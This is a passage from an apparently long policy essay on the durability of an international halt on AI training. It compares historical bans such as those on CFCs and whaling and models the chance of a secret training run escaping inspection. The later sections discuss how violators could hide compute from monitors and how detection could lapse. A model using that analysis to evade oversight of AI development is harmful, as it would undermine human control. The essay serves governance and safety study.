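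Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. Chinese health ministry rules forbade it from 2003, when it was hardly practical. CRISPR, a method developed in 2012, made editing cheap enough for an ordinary laboratory. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born the next year.

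He Jiankui needed only a small team and a fertility clinic for his trial. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some objected, but none made them public. The trial became widely known when a journalist noticed it in a public register and He posted videos about it. Someone who wanted to hide such a trial might have kept it secret for years.

The ban survived the violation and became stricter. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and since 2021 Chinese criminal law has explicitly covered implanting edited embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications for trials that would implant edited embryos. Infobae reports that the new Dutch law also keeps that country's ban. Outrage at He's experiment helped sustain the bans, as did the lack of demand, since most couples at risk of passing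 on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. But interest is returning, and at least two American start-ups announced research on embryo editing in 2025.

This is the clearest case of falling costs leading to a violation. The ban could recover because the violation affected only three children.

### Supersonic flight

Aircraft flying faster than sound cause sonic booms that people on the ground can hear. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months to see whether residents would get used to them. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the share of residents who could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, and that the FAA received over 5,000 claims for damage. The physicist William Shurcliff began campaigning against an American supersonic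 airliner in 1967, and economists who doubted that it would pay for itself joined him. Congress cut off the airliner's funding in 1971.

The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land two years later. The ban was easy to enforce because people across several states would have heard a violator's sonic boom, and few companies wanted to break it. Only British Airways and Air France flew Concorde regularly, mostly over the ocean, until they retired it in 2003. The ban's long duration therefore doesn't show that it could have withstood pressure from companies with a strong reason to break it.

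In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days, in the White House's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. The FAA missed the December deadline and did not publish a proposal until July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill with the same aim in March, and it was waiting in the Senate in July. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the agency hopes to finish its rules by mid-2027. The ban was therefore still in force in late 2026, after 53 years.

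The FAA's proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), would let airlines fly at any speed as long as the boom raised the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, or 18 times the limit. Pilots can meet the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the shock wave back up. The start-up Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in early 2025. Popular Science objects that nobody has yet tested how communities respond to the new aircraft, and that supersonic flight still has its old economic and environmental problems.

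In 1973 the FAA limited the speed of civilian aircraft because it couldn't predict or control the noise of sonic booms well enough to regulate the noise directly. A compute threshold is similarly a stand-in for danger. Regulators could replace the speed limit once engineers could forecast the boom, and governments could relax an AI halt if researchers learned to measure how dangerous a model would be. Most supporters of a halt would welcome that ending, but a government in a hurry might accept the new measurement before anyone has tested it properly.

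### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Whaling had by then driven several species close to extinction, and cheaper mineral and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in most of its uses. Most of the countries that voted for the ban had no whaling industry to lose.

Countries that had a whaling industry found legal ways to continue. Norway had formally objected to the International Whaling Commission's moratorium, so the commission's rules exempted it, and it resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial hunting four years later. Indigenous communities in places such as Alaska and Greenland have a separate exemption to hunt whales for food.

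Japan also objected at first, but withdrew its objection when the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It then used another exemption, for scientific research, to kill more than 10,000 whales over three decades, and the meat went on sale. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific purposes. Japan stopped for one season, then resumed under a new programme. In 2018 the commission rejected Japan's request to resume commercial whaling. Japan left the commission the following June and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

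National pride and politicians from whaling towns kept Japan's whaling policy going. Money can hardly have been the motive, because the Japanese ate over 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s but only a few thousand tonnes by the time Japan left the International Whaling Commission.

The whaling ban has nevertheless done much of what its supporters wanted. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left the International Whaling Commission, and humpback whales have recovered strongly in several oceans. A whale population can replace a few hundred animals lost each year, but an AI halt couldn't withstand a similar amount of continued training. Exemptions for medical or scientific models would also tempt governments the way the research exemption tempted Japan. Exemptions are safer if an outside body approves each use, as the MIRI draft treaty proposes, than if each country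 issues its own permits.

### CFCs

The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, is probably the most successful ban on this list. It phased out CFCs, gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues reported that somebody was cheating. They used air samples from remote stations to work out how much CFC-11, the kind used in foam, was entering the atmosphere. The calculation is simple in principle:

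yearly emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount that breaks down in a year

The gas breaks down slowly and at a roughly known rate, so its concentration should have been falling steadily. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half, which implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source had to be in the north, and other gases in the samples suggested that it was in eastern Asia.

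Two further investigations narrowed down the source of the emissions. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 scientists combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with weather models that traced the air backwards, and found that about 7,000 tonnes a year of the new emissions came from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese officials inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, global emissions had returned to roughly their 2008 to 2012 level.

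Detection and enforcement together took about seven years. That was fast enough to limit the delay in the ozone layer's recovery to a few years at most, but most forbidden training runs would finish in far less time. Training also releases no distinctive gas that inspectors could sample from far away.

Cheap substitutes made the CFC ban much easier to keep. Many spray-can makers switched to propellants that cost less than CFCs, electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, and chemical companies such as DuPont could sell replacements for their own banned products. Rich countries paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Cheating then saved a company only the difference in price between a CFC and its replacement. That difference grew in China when the government restricted the main legal substitute, which also harms the ozone layer, and the foam makers there cheated.

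Cheating for a small gain is easy to deter. By the earlier formula for defection, if a factory saves $100,000 by cheating and has a 10% chance of getting caught, a fine of $900,000 cancels the expected gain. If a country expects a forbidden AI system to be worth $1 trillion, the penalty at the same odds would have to be $9 trillion. Existing models could substitute for better ones in much everyday work, which would help keep ordinary businesses supporting a halt, but they couldn't give a would-be violator what it wants most, an advantage that nobody else has.

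### What the endings have in common

More feasible or cheaper technology led people to want to revise the ban on embryo research and let a single scientist break the ban on genome editing, but neither ban has collapsed. Whether a ban survives that stage seems to depend on how many people want the technology and how much damage one violation does. An AI halt would do badly on both counts, because violating it would get cheaper every year while the potential gains stayed enormous.

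The recombinant DNA rules loosened because the danger turned out to be small, and opponents of a halt can reasonably hope for the same with AI. Outsiders ended Japan's long restraint and have weakened the whaling ban. They had much less effect on the CFC ban, partly because its members refused to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. An AI halt could copy this by denying chips to countries that don't join, as long as its members still control the supply.

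Changing interests weakened some bans and strengthened others. They helped revive supersonic flight, and business demand did much to end the encryption controls described earlier. But chemical companies' interest in selling substitutes helped the CFC ban. A halt on AI development would be stronger if the largest AI companies could make more money from approved models than from forbidden ones.

None of the seven cases combines a highly profitable technology, cheap and hidden violations, and decades of good compliance. The CFC ban comes closest, but most violators had little to gain.

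### The bans nobody remembers

Seven well-known cases are a poor basis for estimating how often bans last. People choose them because something memorable happened, such as a famous conference, a scandal or a surprising success. A ban that failed within a few months usually leaves little record except the law itself. Suppose that of 100 bans, 60 failed within ten years and 40 lasted longer. If historians remembered a tenth of the failures and half of the others, their list would contain 6 failures and 20 successes. Bans would seem to last more than ten years 77% of the time, when the true figure was 40%.

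Some forgotten bans lasted for decades. The Swiss canton of Graubünden kept private cars off its roads from 1900 to 1925, through repeated referendums, while cars became common elsewhere in Europe. New York City banned pinball machines from 1942 to 1976 because officials considered them a form of gambling. Neither case comes up often in debates about AI, perhaps because cars and pinball now seem harmless.

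Technologies that nobody pursued are even harder to count. If scientists privately decide that an idea is too dangerous to develop, or funders quietly turn it down, no law gets passed and no violation makes the news. Such restraint could be common, and a list of formal bans would miss it. It might also be the most durable kind, since nobody has to enforce it. But we can learn little from it about AI, which thousands of people are already pursuing.

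Undiscovered cheating biases the record the other way, making restrictions look more effective than they were. Between 1947 and 1973, under the catch limits that came before the whaling ban, Soviet fleets reported killing 2,710 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere but actually killed more than 48,000. Russian scientists revealed this only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Similar cheating may have gone undetected under some of the bans that look successful today.

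## How likely is a breach over thirty or fifty years?

A single breach might end a halt on AI, whereas past treaties and bans could survive violations. Supporters of a halt therefore need to know how likely even one breach is over several decades.

An attempt begins when someone starts to prepare a dangerous training run in violation of the halt. It is undetected if nobody outside the project discovers it in time to act, and it becomes a breach only if the violator completes the run. The chance of a breach therefore depends on more than the chance of detection. A group with a hidden cluster might escape notice but fail because its data are poor or its training collapses, while a nuclear power might expel inspectors, train openly and succeed because nobody is willing to bomb its data centres.

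Few published models estimate how this kind of risk builds up over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* deals with AI, but it covers months rather than decades and examines whether two countries would still want to comply. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* has the most useful structure, though its subject is secret bomb programmes. Sotos (2017) developed an older, related model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asking how long a civilisation lasts once many people are able to end it. Nobody has the data to fit such a model to an AI halt, so the probabilities below rest mostly on guesses and are meant to illustrate how the risk behaves.

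### Constant and rising risk

The hazard rate is the chance of a breach in a given year, if none has happened before. If it stays at 1% a year, the probability that a halt lasts thirty years without a breach is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The chance of a breach is then 26% over thirty years and about 39% over fifty.

A constant rate is hard to believe in when training gets cheaper every year. Suppose instead that the hazard rate starts at only 0.1% a year and doubles every five years. Then

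chance of a breach within T years = 1 − exp(−h₀(e^{gT} − 1)/g)

where h₀ is the hazard rate on the first day (0.001), g is the rate at which the hazard grows (ln 2 ÷ 5, or about 0.139 a year), T is the number of years since the halt began, e is about 2.718, and exp(x) means e to the power x. The expression h₀(e^{gT} − 1)/g adds up the hazard over all the years.

| Years since the halt began | Hazard constant at 1% | Hazard starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years |
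|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 18% | 10% |
| 30 | 26% | 37% |
| 40 | 33% | 84% |
| 50 | 39% | over 99% |

The halt with the rising hazard is the safer of the two for about 26 years, then quickly becomes much less safe. Because its hazard keeps doubling, a breach becomes more likely than not after 33 years, rather than the 693 years it would take if the hazard stayed at 0.1%. Sotos found the same sensitivity in his model, where the median survival time falls from 600 years to about 190 if the number of dangerous actors grows by just 1% a year.

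By year fifty the formula gives a hazard rate slightly above 100% a year, which makes sense only as an expected number of breaches, not a probability. Growth of this kind has to stop somewhere, and Sotos calls it nonsensical over long periods. If the hazard stopped rising in year 28, when it reaches 5% a year, the thirty-year risk would hardly change, at 36%, but the fifty-year risk would fall to 76%. So the thirty-year figure depends mainly on the starting rate and the speed of growth, while the fifty-year figure also depends on where the growth ends, about which little is known.

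### Where the hazard comes from

It helps to split the hazard rate into parts that one can argue about separately:

hazard rate = actors able to make a dangerous run × share of them who try each year × chance that nothing stops them

The starting rate of 0.1% used above assumes ten capable actors, each with a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year, and a 10% chance that nothing stops an attempt. These inputs are fairly optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* assumes that roughly ten technologically advanced states could build a bomb and that each has a 0.5% chance a year of secretly starting to. It also notes that the IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. With those numbers, and if every undetected attempt counts as a breach, the hazard rate is 0.5% a year. If that rate stays constant, the risk is 14% over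 thirty years and 22% over fifty. If it doubles every five years, the risk is 42% after twenty years and 90% after thirty.

Cheaper training most obviously increases the number of able actors. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts the people and families rich enough to pay for a dangerous biotechnology project, which gives a rough sense of how fast this might happen. About two dozen could afford a $50 billion project, 228 a $10 billion one, and 2,755 a $1 billion one, so the last tenfold fall in price multiplies the number by twelve. These counts overstate the number of able actors, because very few billionaires would want to train a forbidden AI system and they couldn't simply buy the chips during a halt. But if the number rose only in proportion as the cost fell, and the cost fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, the number would double every 3.8 years, so it is not extreme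 to assume that it doubles every five.

Cheaper training also raises the chance that nothing stops an attempt, especially at the hidden sites that worry Koopmanschap and Barten most. That chance can't exceed 100%, so if it starts at 10%, its rise can multiply the hazard by at most ten.

The chance of catching a violation might fall abruptly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* scores violators' ability to hide, which starts at 20 points, and inspectors' ability to detect, which starts at 50. The chance of detection follows an S-shaped curve as the gap between the scores changes. In this model, inspectors catch 89% of attempts when their score is five points above the violators' and 21% when it is five points below. A halt with a curve like this could look safe for many years and then lose most of its protection in two or three, which a smooth doubling of risk doesn't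 capture.

The share of actors who try each year depends more on politics than on price, though the risk of detection also affects it. At the start of the halt in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that cheats despite monitoring just good enough to deter cheating would still succeed 68% of the time. With the most monitoring both countries would willingly pay for, it would succeed 51% of the time. Monitoring can therefore make attempts rare without making them likely to fail. That is adequate against a government that weighs the consequences, but it is poor protection against one that is desperate or badly informed.

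Sotos gives every actor the same yearly chance of acting, but notes that the outcome is worse if the chances vary around the same average. For example, one actor who is certain to try and to succeed is enough to cause a breach, however reluctant the others are.

### Fewer attempts or slower growth

A government could try to lower the risk by reducing the number of attempts, for example through penalties, security guarantees and stigma. Or it could slow the growth of the hazard, mainly by holding back algorithms and chips. The table starts from the same rising hazard as before.

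| Change | Risk over 20 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 37% | over 99% |
| Half as many attempts throughout | 5% | 20% | 98% |
| Hazard doubles every ten years instead of five | 4% | 10% | 36% |
| Both | 2% | 5% | 20% |

Halving the attempts is the better choice for the first sixteen years or so, because it works immediately. Over a longer period, it only delays the risk by about one doubling time. To reduce the fifty-year risk to 36% only by preventing attempts, governments would have to stop about 94% of them.

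The growth rate therefore matters most for a halt meant to outlast one generation. It is also harder to change than the number of attempts, since limits on computing alone probably wouldn't be enough, as Barnett found. Reducing the number of attempts might be worth pursuing first because diplomats know roughly how to do it.

### When nobody knows how large a dangerous run is

People don't know how much compute a dangerous training run needs, though the discussion above assumes they do. This uncertainty is why Scher and colleagues want conservative limits. Earlier sections raised possibilities from below 10²² FLOP, for the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, to more than 10²⁷ FLOP, for a system well beyond GPT-6 Astra.

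Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed tenfold every ten years, or by a factor of 1.26 a year. The hazard rate in the example rises fourfold over the same ten years. If a dangerous run is ten times smaller than people guess, the halt begins at the hazard rate it would otherwise reach after ten years, 0.4% instead of 0.1%. If a dangerous run is ten times larger, the halt begins at 0.025%. The last row of the table gives the average when all five possibilities are equally likely.

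| True size, compared with the guess | Hazard at the start | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times smaller | 1.6% | 29% | 82% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 times smaller | 0.4% | 8% | 35% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| As guessed | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 37% | 84% | over 99% |
| 10 times larger | 0.025% | 0.5% | 3% | 11% | 37% | 84% |
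| 100 times larger | 0.006% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 11% | 37% |
| Average | 0.43% | 8% | 26% | 47% | 66% | 84% |

The average probability of a breach is well above the estimate from the single guess for the first thirty years and well below it after forty. Early on, nearly all the risk comes from cases where a dangerous run is small. If the guess is a hundred times too high, the yearly hazard at the start is 1.5 percentage points higher than estimated, but if it is a hundred times too low, the hazard is less than 0.1 points lower, so the errors don't cancel. After fifty years, a breach is almost certain if the single guess is right, but the halt might still be in place if dangerous runs are much larger than people thought.

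Supporters of a halt who rely on a best guess will underestimate the chance of a breach in the first twenty years, which is 26% rather than 10%. At least on these numbers, it is also an overstatement to say that a fifty-year halt is bound to fail, as some critics might.

If twenty years passed without a breach, the probability of the worst case in the table would fall from 20% to about 5%, because in the worst case the halt would probably have failed by then. Governments could then reasonably be somewhat more confident in the halt, but only after running the risk of a breach for those twenty years.

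### How the model could be wrong

The most hopeful objection to the formula is that real inspectors acquire new tools. The formula assumes that violators improve for fifty years while inspectors only get worse. In the nuclear case, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, new tools came in bursts, usually after a crisis. Cold War anxieties led to the first American spy satellites, and the exposure of the Khan network led investigators to combine trade, shipping and network data.

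If one such improvement halves the hazard from year 15 onwards, the thirty-year risk drops from 37% to 22%. Having it from the first day would have lowered the risk only to 20%, because most of the risk comes late. Delay does more harm in the nuclear model. When the violators' technology improves quickly in that model, bringing an upgrade forward by two years does more good than doubling its size, because more states attempt violations once the inspectors have clearly fallen behind. An AI halt seems likely to resemble the nuclear model in this respect, so governments shouldn't plan on catching up later.

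A failed attempt could also change the chance of later breaches. Governments tightened nuclear inspections after Iraq and criminal penalties for embryo editing after He Jiankui, and catching an AI project halfway might frighten them into better enforcement. It might equally convince them that their rivals are cheating. If they then went back to racing, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, detecting the breach would end the agreement. The effect probably depends on who was caught, since a small company would be easy to punish and forgive, unlike the United States or China.

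The formula treats attempts as independent, but they almost certainly aren't. The game that Roussel and colleagues analyse implies that one state's attempt can provoke another's. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett maps how the failures he lists can worsen or cause one another. For example, a state that refuses inspection makes every failure of hardware control worse and can directly cause restrictions on research to collapse.

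Dependence between breaches can lower the risk of a first breach if the expected number of breaches stays the same. If breaches came in groups of three, because three violators exploited the same gap in enforcement at once, the halt could fail on only a third as many occasions, and the thirty-year risk would fall from 37% to 14%. But dependence could also increase the expected number of breaches. If rumours of one secret project drove several governments to start their own, a decade of rivalry could contain more attempts than the previous thirty years. A model with a smooth hazard would capture almost none of this increase.

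Finally, a halt can end without a breach. Members can withdraw openly, as five countries did from the landmine ban, or decide that the halt isn't worth the burden of enforcing it, as both countries eventually do in *Agreements Have a Clock*. This risk needs its own hazard rate. If controls on research kept the thirty-year risk of a breach to 10%, and the halt also had a 1% chance each year of ending in open withdrawal, it would have a 33% chance of failing either way within thirty years. Most of that risk would come from withdrawal, which better detection does little to prevent.

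### What past cases can't settle

Historical rates are an alternative to these guesses, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* tries to estimate one for secret nuclear programmes. It counts four that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, or about one every eight or nine years. Two had begun before 1991, and leaving those out halves the rate. Even with all four, the sample is so small that a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 30% a year.

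The count also includes only discovered programmes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) acknowledges that the public would not know about a programme that was kept secret well enough, though it gives some reasons to think there have been few. Secret weapons don't deter other states, so states usually want others to know about theirs, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors concealed. Still, two of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa, did not promptly announce them. The global monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but North Korea announced those tests itself.

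Someone who violated an AI halt would have less reason to disclose it, since a forbidden model can be useful to its owner even if no one else knows it exists.

A larger problem is that past breach rates reveal little about whether the hazard is growing. Compare a halt with a constant hazard of 0.5% a year to one whose hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every five years. Each has about a 90% chance of lasting twenty years without a breach, and if both did, an observer could not tell them apart by their records. Over the full fifty years, the chance of a breach is 22% for the first and over 99% for the second.
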